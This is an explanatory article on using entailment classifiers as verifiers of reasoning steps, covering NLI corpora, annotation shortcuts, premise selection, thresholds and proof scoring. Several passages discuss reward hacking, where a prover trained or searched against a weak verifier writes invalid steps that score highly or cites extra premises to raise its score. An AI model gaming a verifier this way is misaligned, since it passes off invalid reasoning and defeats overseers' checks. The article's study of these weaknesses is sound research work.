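# Entailment classifiers as verifiers of reasoning steps, and the shortcuts they rely on

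## What a step verifier has to decide, and what an entailment classifier is

A step verifier is a model that reads one step of a written argument and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1, for whether the conclusion follows from the premises. One easy way to get a step verifier is to start from an entailment classifier. Language researchers developed these classifiers for a related purpose, which is to estimate the probability that one piece of text follows from another.

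Step verifiers are in demand because language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a correct answer is weak evidence that the reasoning was good. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, cite a benchmark of olympiad-level mathematics on which 51.8 percent of correct answers had errors in their reasoning. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, argue that evaluators should assess the validity of intermediate steps in its own right, since final-answer accuracy does little to show what went wrong.

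### A step about trees and soil

A step consists of one or more premises together with the single conclusion drawn from them. Take these two premises:

- Tree roots reduce soil erosion.
- Planting trees increases the number of trees in an environment.

Entailment, as researchers use the word for ordinary language, is looser than logical consequence. It holds when a reader who accepts the premises should accept the conclusion, and readers supply a good deal of everyday knowledge. In an example lightly reworded from *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search* (Yang, Deng and Chen, 2022), most readers would conclude from two premises that planting trees decreases soil erosion. The conclusion does not strictly follow, because neither premise includes the fact that trees have roots or rules out that digging the holes loosens more soil than the new roots will ever hold.

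Here is the same pair of premises with three different conclusions:

| Conclusion | Does it follow? | Words that also occur in the premises |
|---|---|---|
| Planting trees decreases soil erosion. | Yes | 4 of 5 |
| Planting trees increases soil erosion. | No | 5 of 5 |
| Planting trees increases the number of trees in an environment. | Yes, but it only repeats a premise | All |

The invalid conclusion uses only words from the premises, while the valid one needs a word ("decreases") that neither premise contains. A classifier that relied on shared words would rank the invalid conclusion higher. The repeated premise is a trivial step because the premises entail it but it adds nothing. Yang and colleagues found that an earlier proof-writing system produced almost exactly this repetition, and they say such a model resorts to copying when it has trouble generating a conclusion.

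Steps combine into an entailment tree, a proof in ordinary sentences. Its leaves are given facts, and every other node is the conclusion of a step. In the soil example, the root is "Planting trees prevents soil from washing away", and the conclusion about erosion is an intermediate node. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) introduced EntailmentBank, the standard collection of such trees. It contains 1,840 trees that explain answers to grade-school science questions, with 5,881 steps in total, or about three per tree. A typical step combines two sentences. Trained annotators wrote the trees by hand, spending roughly twenty minutes per question. They were told that each conclusion should be one that "a person would typically infer".

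### Natural-language inference and its corpora

Entailment classifiers learn from datasets for natural-language inference (NLI). According to *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018), nearly all NLI datasets contain examples made up of a premise, a hypothesis and a label for the relation between them. The label is usually entailment (the hypothesis follows from the premise), contradiction (the premise rules it out) or neutral (neither). When someone applies an NLI model to a reasoning step, the step's conclusion is the hypothesis.

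The Stanford NLI corpus, or SNLI, made large neural classifiers practical with its 570,152 pairs. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) describe it in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They paid about 2,500 online workers to write it. Each worker saw the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions offered "There are animals outdoors" as an entailment, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as neutral, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a contradiction. The workers therefore wrote each hypothesis to fit a label that was already fixed.

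Tying every pair of sentences to one photographed scene let workers assume that both sentences were about the same things. Without that assumption, "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" doesn't contradict "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean", because the sentences could be about different boats. General statements about tree roots have no photo to support the assumption.

For about a tenth of the pairs, four more workers chose a label without seeing the original one. All five labels agreed in 58 percent of these cases, and at least three agreed in 98 percent. Agreement was lowest on the neutral label. Bowman and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the uncertainty of inference in natural language. That seems right, because it is unclear how much a reader may assume before "might be true" becomes "is true".

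*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) extended the procedure beyond photo captions. Its corpus, MultiNLI, has 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten genres, including fiction, government documents, travel guides and telephone calls. Workers again read a premise and wrote one sentence for each label, and agreement was almost the same as for SNLI. The method is cheap and keeps the labels balanced, but it leaves cues in the sentences workers write. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) correctly predicted about 67 percent of SNLI labels from those sentences alone, without the premise.

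An entailment classifier is a model trained on pairs like these. It usually reads the premise and hypothesis as one text and returns a probability for each label. A step verifier needs only the probability of entailment, because a conclusion labeled neutral or contradiction does not follow from the premises. A verifier should reject both "Planting trees increases soil erosion", which contradicts the premises, and "Planting trees raises house prices", which is unrelated to them.

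### Following, being true and being useful

Someone who calls a step "good" may mean that the conclusion follows, that the premises are true, or that the step brings the proof closer to its goal. A single score tends not to distinguish these meanings.

*BaRDa* (Clark, Dalvi Mishra and Tafjord, 2023) presents a dataset built to separate validity from truth. One of its steps concludes that a magnet can pick up pencils from the premises that a magnet can pick up wooden objects and that a pencil is made of wood. The first premise is false, but the step is valid because anyone who accepted the premises ought to accept the conclusion. The opposite case is easier to miss. An example is concluding that armor conducts electricity from the premises that armor is made of metal and that metal conducts heat. All three statements are true, but the conclusion does not follow from the premises.

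Clark and colleagues tested four GPT models on 3,000 such steps. GPT-4 correctly accepted 92.1 percent of the valid steps that contained only true sentences. It correctly rejected 90.0 percent of the invalid steps that contained a falsehood, but only 42.1 percent of the invalid steps that contained only true sentences. Those models are long out of date, but any verifier is worth testing for the same error, since a capable prover will mostly write true sentences.

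One remedy is to keep separate scores, as *Entailer* (2022) does for whether the model believes a statement and whether a set of premises entails it. In *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024) argue that yes-or-no entailment labels are noisy because each annotator uses a different threshold, somewhere between strict deduction and fallible common sense. Their human annotators instead rated relevance, factual acceptability, redundancy and overall sufficiency on scales from 1 to 5, with more than thirty written conditions defining the scores. Raw agreement reached 79 percent, compared with 70 and 61 percent in two earlier collections with looser instructions.

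Only 27 percent of about a thousand steps written by GPT-4 and ChatGPT passed Weir and colleagues' sufficiency test. The share of valid steps may be higher, because the rubric also penalizes irrelevant premises and, on the science questions, false ones. Even so, the result suggests that a verifier may have to catch many bad steps.

A single score can also mix validity with usefulness. Yang and colleagues call a copied premise "technically valid but not useful", but they trained their verifier with copied premises as examples of invalid steps. This makes sense if the aim is better proofs, but it means that a low score no longer shows whether an inference was wrong or just not useful. Lee and Hockenmaier observe that researchers often use one evaluator for several criteria without checking that it transfers. They point to a commonsense reasoning benchmark on which an NLI-type classifier did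 well at judging whether steps agreed with the supplied evidence, but scored more than 10 points below prompted language models at judging whether steps were valid.

A verifier built from an entailment classifier should judge whether a step is valid. Checking facts is a separate job, so the verifier makes no mistake when it passes the example of the magnet and the wooden pencil. Usefulness is harder to ignore, because if the score leaves it out, repeating a premise reliably earns a high score.

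### The prover, and two ways for a verifier to fail

The model that writes the steps is called the prover, a term from the theory of interactive proofs. Two standards for a verifier come from the same theory. A verifier is complete if it accepts valid steps and sound if it rejects invalid ones. An invalid step that the verifier accepts is called a false accept. If the verifier outputs a score between 0 and 1, someone has to choose the threshold for accepting a step, and raising it makes the verifier more sound but less complete.

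Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, give a formal version for whole solutions to mathematics problems. Write $v(x,z)$ for the verifier's score on solution $z$ to problem $x$, and $\mathcal{H}$ for a family of provers. Soundness then requires that for every prover $\pi'$ in $\mathcal{H}$ and every problem $x$,

$$\pi'(x) \text{ incorrect} \implies v(x,\pi'(x)) = 0.$$

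Soundness must hold for "every prover", so it covers whatever any model in the family might write, including a model meant to fool the verifier. No neural network meets that standard, and Kirchner and colleagues settle for a low rate of false accepts on inputs that a limited amount of adversarial optimization can produce. A good result on a fixed test set is not enough to show that a verifier meets even this weaker standard, because the test set measures false accepts only on the kinds of steps it contains.

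### Filtering, ranking and training

The simplest use of a verifier score is as a filter that discards each step scoring below a threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that 27 of every 100 steps are valid, and that the verifier accepts 90 percent of valid steps and 10 percent of invalid ones. About 24 valid and 7 invalid steps survive, so nearly a quarter of the accepted steps are still wrong, but the prover would have made those errors without the filter too.

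Ranking is more demanding. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) defines best-of-n selection as generating n candidates and keeping the one with the highest score. That candidate may be good, or the verifier may have scored it too high, and the chance of such an error grows with the number of candidates. The same applies when scores guide a search through partial proofs, as in the system of Yang and colleagues. Gaining reward by exploiting errors in the scorer instead of doing the task is called reward hacking. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) treats it as a problem even when the scores are used only for selection and not to train the generator.

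In reinforcement learning the score becomes the reward. The prover writes steps, the verifier scores them, and an update makes high-scoring steps more probable next time. Developers commonly add a KL penalty, which keeps the prover's outputs close to those of its starting model. With $\pi$ for the current prover, $\pi_0$ for the starting model and $r$ for the verifier's score, training maximizes

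$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the two models' output distributions have drifted apart and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The penalty limits how far the prover can travel. It does nothing to correct the score.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared best-of-n selection with reinforcement learning, using the same kind of imperfect scorer for both. Best-of-n stays near the starting model, with a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is only about 6 for a thousand candidates. Reinforcement learning moved much further because each update begins where the last one ended. So the optimization pressure on the verifier generally rises from filtering to ranking to training. This order is a rule of thumb, since a very large n can apply more pressure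 than a brief training run, and Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization across methods.

A stronger prover trained against a weak step verifier built from an entailment classifier might learn to write steps that pass without being valid. Valid steps score well too, so a capable prover that starts out writing mostly sensible steps could instead raise its reward by writing better ones. But the training uses no evidence of validity except the verifier's score. If the verifier gives 0.90 to "Planting trees decreases soil erosion" and 0.95 to "Planting trees increases soil erosion", the updates favour the second sentence, which is false, and a prover that finds the pattern behind the error can use it on every topic. Kirchner and colleagues could compare each final answer with a key and make the result part of the prover's reward, but there is no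 key for a lone step about soil erosion.

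## Turning an entailment classifier into a step verifier

An off-the-shelf entailment classifier takes one premise and one hypothesis. A written argument has many sentences and often doesn't mark which ones support which. Anyone building a verifier therefore has to decide how to cut the text into steps, which premises to pair with each step, what to train on, where to set the threshold, and how to combine the step scores into one score for the whole proof.

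Yang and colleagues built NLProofS in 2022. It is a good worked example because it handles each of these decisions simply, and because they measured how much the verifier helped. Its models are tiny by current standards. The prover is a fine-tuned T5-large, a text-generating model with 737 million parameters. The verifier is a separate model, fine-tuned from RoBERTa-large, a pretrained network that classifies text.

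### Cutting the text into steps

The prover in NLProofS writes each step on its own line in a fixed notation, so the proof does not have to be split into steps afterward. Each line cites the supporting facts by number, as in "sent1 & sent2 -> int1", and then states the new conclusion in words. Simple rules discard malformed lines, such as those that cite a premise the proof has not reached yet.

Ordinary reasoning text has to be split into steps before a classifier can check it. In *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) treat each sentence as a step, and warn that sentences combining several facts would need further splitting. In *LCoT-GV*, Jaulmes and Alam (2026) work with much longer chains and split them at words such as "So", "Actually" and "Wait", which tend to mark a turn in the reasoning.

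A long step can hide an error among several correct statements, so short steps make it easier to say where an argument went wrong. But a step can also be too short to judge. For example, nobody can assess "So it is smaller" without knowing what "it" is.

Judging each step of a chain separately and combining the results seems to work better than judging the whole chain at once. Jacovi and colleagues compared the two methods using macro-F1, which averages performance over the "correct" and "incorrect" labels so that a model can't score well by always giving the same answer. Judging step by step raised GPT-3's score from 35.6 to 71.9 and that of Google's PaLM 2 from 61.9 to 76.4.

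### Choosing the premises

The simplest way to check a step is to show the verifier everything written so far. This leaves nothing out, but most of the text is irrelevant to the step. Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured how much the irrelevant text hurts verification. They had GPT-3.5-turbo write solutions in a format called Natural Program, in which the model numbers the facts in the question and begins each step with the numbers of the premises it uses. To check a step, they showed the same model only that step and its cited premises. A solution passed only if all its steps passed.

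The test used 100 solutions from each of six datasets, half of them valid. Accuracy averaged 69 percent with only the cited premises and 57 percent with all the earlier statements. When the model checked the whole solution at once, accuracy was 52 percent, barely better than guessing, because it called nearly everything correct. Even in the best setting, the model accepted 46 percent of the flawed solutions.

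Restricting the premises works only if the prover cites the right ones. In one of Ling and colleagues' examples, the prover calculated April's rainfall from the March figure and the difference between the two months, but cited only the difference. The verifier rejected the step even though the arithmetic was right. They count this as a success, which is reasonable because the cited premise doesn't support the conclusion. Rejections like this help explain why final answers became slightly less accurate when they used the verifier as a filter.

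Citations are harder to get from loose prose. *Graph of Verification* (2025) argues that extracting a minimal set of premises from such prose is unreliable, and checks blocks of steps instead. Training adds another concern, because a prover that picks its own citations has some control over what the verifier reads.

Leaving out irrelevant statements does not help when a relevant one is wrong. You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, therefore base each judgment only on claims already found sound. Their method, ARES, goes through the claims in order. An entailment model gives the probability that the current premise set entails the next claim, and ARES then adds that claim to the set with the same probability. It repeats the whole pass $N$ times, and the score of claim $C_k$ is the average

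$$\hat\tau_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{E}(P_k^{(i)}, C_k),$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the entailment model and $P_k^{(i)}$ is the premise set that $C_k$ met on pass $i$. Suppose the first claim scores 0.8, and the second scores 0.9 when the first is in the set and 0.1 when it is not. The second claim then ends up with about 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

With GPT-4o-mini as the entailment model, ARES averaged a macro-F1 of 72.1 over four datasets. Most of its lead came from synthetic proofs in which You et al. had deleted a rule, so that one bad step invalidated the steps after it. ARES scored 90.3 on these proofs, against 62.8 for a single prompt that judged the whole chain. On PRMBench, which has more natural mathematical reasoning, the single prompt did about as well as ARES (64.3 against 64.0), and with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, it did better (67.5 against 63.6). So the method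 helps when errors spread to later steps, which You et al. say is uncommon in naturally occurring data.

The "guarantees" in their title cover only sampling error. For a chain of ten claims, 265 passes are enough to put every estimate within 0.1 of its true value with 90 percent probability, where the true value is the average score the entailment model would give over all possible premise sets. If the model's average score for an invalid step is 0.95, more sampling only brings the estimate closer to that wrong value.

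ARES's score doesn't measure only whether a step is valid. It gives a low score to a conclusion that follows validly from an earlier mistake, because the mistake is no longer among the premises. (*LogicTrack* (2026) also builds only on verified conclusions, which it checks with a formal solver.) This scoring is useful for deciding which claims in a finished argument to believe, but as a reward it would penalize good inferences for coming after a bad one. Jacovi and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving the correctness of a logical step undefined if it follows an incorrect one.

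### Formatting the input and finding invalid steps

NLProofS shuffles the premises, joins them into one text, appends the conclusion, and has RoBERTa classify the result as valid or invalid. Shuffling stops the classifier from using the order of the premises as a clue. Joining them lets it combine facts, which it must do to judge the step about trees and soil. Some older metrics compare a conclusion with one earlier statement at a time, and You et al. found that these metrics can't detect errors that depend on several premises. However, joined premises are unfamiliar input for a classifier trained only on single premises.

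The valid training examples come straight from the reference proofs in EntailmentBank. That dataset contains no invalid steps, so Yang and colleagues produced them automatically from the valid ones:

- They deleted some of the premises.
- They replaced one premise with a distractor, which they found using BM25, a search method that ranks texts by shared words.
- They replaced the conclusion with a copy of one of the premises.

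For RuleTaker, a dataset of synthetic sentences generated from templates, they negated the conclusion instead of copying a premise.

This recipe requires very few resources, and the first two methods have the advantage of leaving the conclusion unchanged. The same conclusion appears in both valid and invalid examples, so the classifier can't use it alone to tell them apart. But some of the labels are doubtful. If "Planting trees increases the number of trees in an environment" is deleted from the soil step, most readers would still accept that planting trees decreases soil erosion. Deleting a premise also tends to lower lexical overlap, the share of the conclusion's words that occur in the premises, so these examples could teach the classifier that high overlap means a valid step. The copied premises could teach it the opposite. None of the three methods produces a step like "Planting trees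 increases soil erosion", where the premises are right but the conclusion reverses the direction of the effect.

Human labels can cover errors that a prover really makes. For *Entailer*, a question-answering system also from 2022, an early version of the model wrote proofs of wrong answers to 1,313 science questions. For example, it concluded that "A rabbit has six legs" because a rabbit is an animal and animals have six legs. At least three crowdworkers judged each proof, marking the premises and the inference separately, which produced 3,391 labeled inferences. Separate labels matter for proofs like the rabbit example, where the inference is roughly valid and only the premise about animals is false.

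Collecting such labels costs more than deleting premises, and the labels cover only the mistakes one prover made at one time. Labels from a stronger language model are cheaper. Weir and colleagues had GPT-4 label about 24,000 steps in each of two domains, using the same rubric as their human annotators, and then trained a RoBERTa classifier on those labels.

The invalid examples need to be hard, whatever their source. Yang and colleagues tried a dataset whose invalid goals came from unrelated examples. An ordinary RoBERTa classifier could solve it almost perfectly, because those goals shared very few words with the supporting facts.

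### Setting the threshold

By default, a classifier chooses the most probable label, which for two labels means a threshold of 0.5. There is no reason to think this threshold gives the right balance between soundness and completeness. In *Natural Language Deduction through Search over Statement Compositions*, Bostrom, Sprague and colleagues (2022) used an entailment classifier to decide when a proof had reached its goal. They labeled 300 of their system's conclusions by hand, half of them chosen because the classifier was least sure about them. Cross-validation on these labels gave a threshold of 0.81.

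You et al. try every score that occurs in a training split as the threshold and keep the one with the best macro-F1. This is sensible for comparing methods, but macro-F1 is probably the wrong target for a reward because it doesn't measure what happens after an error. Rejecting a valid step wastes some training signal, but if the verifier accepts an invalid step, the prover can learn to repeat it. It would be safer to fix a tolerable rate of false accepts first, then take the lowest threshold that achieves it. The labels should come from steps that the prover itself has written.

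### From step scores to a proof score

NLProofS scores a proof by its weakest step. Every given fact has a score of 1. A conclusion $u$ that a step $s$ derives from premises $v_1,\dots,v_l$ has the score

$$\mathrm{score}(u) = \min\big(\mathrm{score}(s),\ \mathrm{score}(v_1),\dots,\mathrm{score}(v_l)\big),$$

and the score of the root is the score of the proof. The score of each step is itself an average of the verifier's score and the prover's own probability for the step.

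Here is a three-step proof with invented numbers. Step 1 concludes from the usual two premises that planting trees decreases soil erosion. Step 2 concludes from two further facts that soil washing away is a kind of erosion. Step 3 combines these conclusions into "Planting trees prevents soil from washing away".

| Step | Verifier | Prover | Average | Score of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
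| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 | min(0.70, 1, 1) = 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.95 | min(0.95, 1, 1) = 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.90 | min(0.90, 0.70, 0.95) = 0.70 |

The proof scores 0.70, and improving the last step could not raise that. The verifier's score for step 1 was inconclusive, but averaging it with the prover's confidence raised the step's score. With the verifier's scores alone, the proof would get 0.50.

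Multiplying the three averages gives 0.60. The gap between the minimum and the product grows with length, since ten steps at 0.95 each have a minimum of 0.95 and a product of 0.60. A product makes sense if each score is an independent probability that the step is valid, because a longer proof then has more chances to fail. But a verifier's errors may well be correlated, and the product can give a careful proof a lower score because it spells out more steps. The minimum doesn't penalize length, so a prover can also add safe but pointless steps without lowering its score.

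A third rule, which Ling and colleagues use, accepts a proof only if every step passes. With a fixed threshold, this is equivalent to the minimum rule, since the lowest score clears the threshold exactly when all the scores do. It also penalizes long proofs. If a verifier accepts 97 percent of valid steps and its errors are independent, it accepts only 74 percent of valid ten-step proofs.

*Entailer* uses one model with 11 billion parameters to propose premises for a hypothesis and produce the separate scores for truth and entailment. It multiplies the entailment score by the premises' truth scores to get the proof score. The argument about the magnet and the wooden pencil might get 0.95 for entailment, 0.05 for the premise about wooden objects and 0.98 for the other premise, for a product of about 0.05. The product doesn't show which part failed, so the separate scores are worth storing,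 and a prover's reward for validity should use the entailment score alone. *VeriCoT* (2025) keeps a similar division, with a prompted language model judging the premises and a formal check for the logic.

*Entailer* answered 75.2 percent of the questions in one science dataset correctly, the same as when the model answered directly without a proof, but its explanations were more convincing than another system's. In a sample of 100 proofs of correct answers, human judges said the conclusion clearly followed in over 70 percent, compared with 34 percent for the other system's explanations.

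Its developers also examined 51 questions that the proofs got wrong and the direct answers got right. False beliefs caused 33 percent of these failures and bad reasoning 47 percent. The most common reasoning error was the near-tautology, in which a premise restated the hypothesis, and all of these had passed the entailment scoring.

### What the verifier added in NLProofS

NLProofS uses its scores to guide a search. The search starts with a proof that the prover writes in one pass, which is stored as a graph of facts, steps and conclusions. Each round samples part of the graph, has the prover suggest several next steps, and scores them. If a new step gives an existing conclusion a higher score, the step replaces the old derivation, and the change carries through to everything that depends on that conclusion. The search ends when a round changes nothing. It takes 4.4 seconds per problem, twice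 as long as writing the proof step by step without a search.

Yang and colleagues tested the parts on EntailmentBank's Task 2, where the prover has to build a proof from 25 sentences, some of them irrelevant. The table shows the share of proofs that exactly matched the reference, with the standard deviation over five training runs.

| Version | Exact matches (%) |
|---|---|
| Search with prover and verifier scores averaged | 33.3 ± 1.5 |
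| Search with the prover's score alone | 31.9 ± 1.3 |
| No search | 31.8 ± 1.4 |
| Search with the verifier's score alone | 29.7 ± 0.8 |

Adding the verifier to the search gained 1.4 points, about the size of the variation between runs. Following the verifier alone was worse than not searching. The search may have kept finding steps that the verifier overrated, in which case training might do the same. The measure could also explain the result, because it compares each proof with a single reference tree and counts any other valid proof as wrong. A verifier that judges validity well could lose points by preferring a valid proof that the annotators didn't write, and the prover's score would help because the prover has learned to imitate the annotators.

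Human judgments were more favorable. Yang and colleagues labeled 100 steps from each system by hand and judged 77 percent valid for the full system, 65 percent for the system without the search, and 43 percent for an earlier system that wrote whole proofs at once. The 12-point gain from searching is a little under two standard errors, so it's encouraging but not conclusive.

Bostrom and colleagues got a similar result by a different method. Their generator isn't given the goal, so the goal can't bias its conclusions, and annotators judged 82 percent of its steps valid. Withholding the goal made the system less complete, and it reached only 53 percent of the provable goals when the facts included distractors. NLProofS gives its prover the goal and relies on the verifier to catch unsupported steps generated to reach it.

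High accuracy on RuleTaker depended on the verifier. The task is to decide whether a statement is provable, disprovable or neither, and to give a proof where one exists. Answer accuracy was 99.3 percent with either the averaged score or the verifier's score alone, but 67.0 percent with the prover's score alone. The prover was trained only on valid steps, so it was not trained to give invalid ones low scores. The contrast with EntailmentBank suggests that a small classifier can learn validity almost perfectly when strict rules and templates define it, but much less well when it depends on the judgment of ordinary readers.

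When Yang and colleagues gave the system an idealized verifier that always awarded full marks to reference steps, exact matches rose by only 0.8 points. An idealized prover that always included the reference steps among its suggestions added 29.2 points, and combining it with the idealized verifier added another 8.9. The prover was the bottleneck in 2022 because it gave the verifier few good steps to choose from, but as provers improve, more of the outcome depends on the verifier.

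### Trained classifiers and prompted language models

Many newer systems have no trained classifier and instead ask a general language model whether a step follows, partly for accuracy. Jacovi and colleagues compared an NLI classifier with 11 billion parameters to prompted models. The classifier beat them at checking evidence, with a macro-F1 of 88.4, but came last at judging validity, with 47.3 against 77.6 for PaLM 2. They conclude that training on simple factual claims doesn't carry over to complex logical structures. The classifier also rejected too many steps, while the prompted models leaned toward calling steps correct. Prompted models have improved a great deal since then, so the gap in accuracy is probably wider today.

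A prompted model can also explain its verdicts. The verifier in *SAFE* (2026) returns a verdict on each step, a written diagnosis and advice for correcting it, and the generator then revises the step. A classifier returns only a score, such as 0.31, so the generator has no explanation to guide its revision.

Cost used to be a clear reason to choose a classifier over a prompted model. Weir and colleagues point out that a search makes hundreds of calls to the verifier for every question, which made GPT-4 impractical as a filter. Prompted checking has since become cheaper, partly because splitting the work lets smaller models do it. *NCV* (2025) splits a long chain into short yes-or-no questions for this reason. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), a modest model that checked mathematics solutions step by step slightly outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro judging the same solutions directly, at an estimated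 cost of $0.97 instead of $9.32. Prompted checking is still expensive for reinforcement learning, which needs a score for every step of every proof the prover samples.

Training a classifier on the right data can remove much of its disadvantage. In Weir and colleagues' tests, an off-the-shelf NLI classifier scored 45 on steps from science questions and 44 on steps about Wikipedia facts. GPT-4 with the full rubric and examples scored 59 and 53. The RoBERTa classifier trained on GPT-4's labels scored 66 and 56, and it is far cheaper to run than GPT-4. This is the most promising method here for building a fast verifier in one domain, though the classifier was tested on steps from the same kind of source as its training data.

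LCoT-GV shows that an NLI classifier can still be useful in 2026 for checking long chains of reasoning. These chains can run to thousands of steps, and Jaulmes and Alam chose a local classifier to avoid repeated language-model calls. A DeBERTa classifier compares each new step with recent text from several branches of the reasoning and adds an entailment or contradiction link wherever its score exceeds 0.7. A second network then uses the whole graph to predict whether the final answer is correct.

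Compared with a similar method that builds its graphs with a language model, LCoT-GV was 6 to 11 points more accurate on code and graduate-level science questions, and 7 to 11 points less accurate on competition mathematics. It is hard to tell how much the classifier contributed to these results. Removing the contradiction links lowered accuracy by at most 2.4 points, and most of the predictive power came from a numerical summary of each step's content. On code, a baseline that used only the chain's length reached about 80 percent, compared with 89 for the full system. The classifier's task here is also much easier than a step verifier's, because a wrong link is only one weak clue among thousands and no step passes or fails on a single score.

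## Checking steps that have several premises

A deductive step has at least two premises, and its conclusion follows only from them together. Most NLI training pairs have a single premise, usually one sentence long, so a classifier trained on them gets little training in combining facts. Sanyal, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Machines Better at Complex Reasoning?*, point out this limitation in SNLI and MultiNLI and suspect that it encourages shortcuts.

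The three common workarounds are joining the premises into one text, scoring each premise separately and keeping the highest score, and training the classifier on steps with several premises. NLProofS joins the premises and also trains on such steps.

### Joining the premises or taking the maximum

Trivedi, Kwon and colleagues (2019), in *Repurposing Entailment for Multi-Hop Question Answering Tasks*, wrote the two scoring rules as formulas. Let $f(P,H)$ be the classifier's probability that text $P$ entails $H$. For premises $P_1,\dots,P_n$, the rules are

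$$\text{joined: } f(P_1P_2\cdots P_n,\,H) \qquad\qquad \text{maximum: } \max_i f(P_i,H).$$

The table applies both rules to the soil example, with invented scores. The last column assumes a classifier that can combine the two premises.

| Conclusion | "Tree roots reduce soil erosion" alone | "Planting trees increases the number of trees in an environment" alone | Maximum | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
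| Planting trees decreases soil erosion (valid) | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Planting trees increases soil erosion (invalid) | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Neither premise should get a high score alone, because the one about roots doesn't mention planting and the one about planting doesn't mention soil. The maximum score is therefore low, and with a threshold of 0.5 the verifier rejects a valid step.

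The second row shows a false accept. The premise about planting is irrelevant to erosion, but it shares the words "planting trees increases" with the conclusion, so a classifier that relies on shared words could give it a high score. The premise about roots is evidence against the conclusion, but taking the maximum discards its low score.

A lenient classifier might accept the valid step from the premise about roots alone, because it is common knowledge that planting adds trees. Leniency doesn't help when the missing premise is unfamiliar. In *JustLogic* (2025), a benchmark with 7,000 deduction problems, no true conclusion follows from only some of its premises. If a classifier judged each premise separately and made no mistakes, the maximum rule would reject every valid conclusion that needs more than one premise.

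When a step's score is the maximum over its premises, adding premises can never lower it. Suppose each irrelevant premise has an independent 2 percent chance of scoring above the threshold by mistake. An invalid step with two irrelevant premises then passes about 4 percent of the time, and one with twenty passes about 33 percent. A prover that picks its own citations could raise its score just by citing more premises.

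No other simple rule for combining the separate scores would work much better, because the scores don't capture how the premises relate to each other. Splitting the conclusion is easier in principle, since a conclusion follows exactly when all its parts do. But in *NLI under the Microscope*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2025) found that GPT-4o labeled 88.5 percent of SNLI examples correctly when it judged the whole hypothesis, but 81.9 percent when they derived the label from its judgments of the parts.

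Joining is vulnerable to distracting sentences. In an example from Trivedi and colleagues, the question is where Facebook was launched, and two sentences together show that the answer is Cambridge. The maximum rule picks Silicon Valley because a distracting sentence closely resembles "Facebook was launched in Silicon Valley". Joining keeps the two useful sentences together, but it also includes the distracting one, which lowers the classifier's confidence in Cambridge.

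Neither rule was clearly better on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions that require several facts. Joining scored 47.6 percent with one kind of word embedding and 42.6 with another, while taking the maximum scored 45.2 and 47.6. Trivedi and colleagues' own system, which weights each sentence by its relevance and combines the sentences inside the network, scored 54.8 and 55.8. Without the relevance weights, its score with the second embedding fell to 50.6.

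Irrelevant sentences therefore seem to cause much of the trouble with joining premises. This fits Ling and colleagues' finding that verification improves when the model is given only the premises a step cites. Some recent systems that check reasoning in formal logic take the same approach. *Prove What You Can* (2026) has a language model list the supporting premises for every derivation, then checks that the cited items exist and that the citations aren't circular. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) tests each step against only the statements it cites, taken together. Under that test, an argument can establish its final conclusion even if some of its steps aren't supported by the statements they cite.

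### The maximum rule in a search reward

The maximum rule is still in use as a reward. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Correcting RAG*, built a system that answers questions from retrieved documents. It runs a tree search over possible answers and scores them with RoBERTa-large-mnli, an off-the-shelf NLI classifier. For an answer with sentences $u_1,\dots,u_L$ and a set $\mathcal{E}$ of evidence snippets, the reward is

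$$R = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}}\big[w_{\text{ent}}P_{\text{ent}}(e,u_l)+w_{\text{neu}}P_{\text{neu}}(e,u_l)+w_{\text{con}}P_{\text{con}}(e,u_l)\big],$$

where the three probabilities are for entailment, neutral and contradiction. Xu and colleagues make $w_{\text{con}}$ strongly negative so that the search abandons answers that contradict the evidence.

Taking the maximum can cancel most of that penalty. Suppose the weights for entailment, neutral and contradiction are 1, −0.5 and −5, and that one snippet clearly contradicts a sentence while another is about something else. The contradicting snippet scores about −5 and the unrelated one about −0.5. The maximum is −0.5, so the contradiction lowers the score no more than a lack of support would. The full penalty applies only if every snippet contradicts the sentence. A sentence that correctly combines two snippets scores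 too low, because neither snippet entails it alone.

Adding the search to a standard retrieval system still raised exact-match accuracy from 25.8 to 31.2 percent, averaged over six datasets. The contradiction rate fell from 0.15 to 0.06, but this is weaker evidence because RoBERTa-large-mnli also measured the contradictions. The reward may work reasonably well here because an answer can state each fact in its own sentence, which a single snippet can support. The maximum is least reliable for sentences that combine facts, which a step verifier has to judge.

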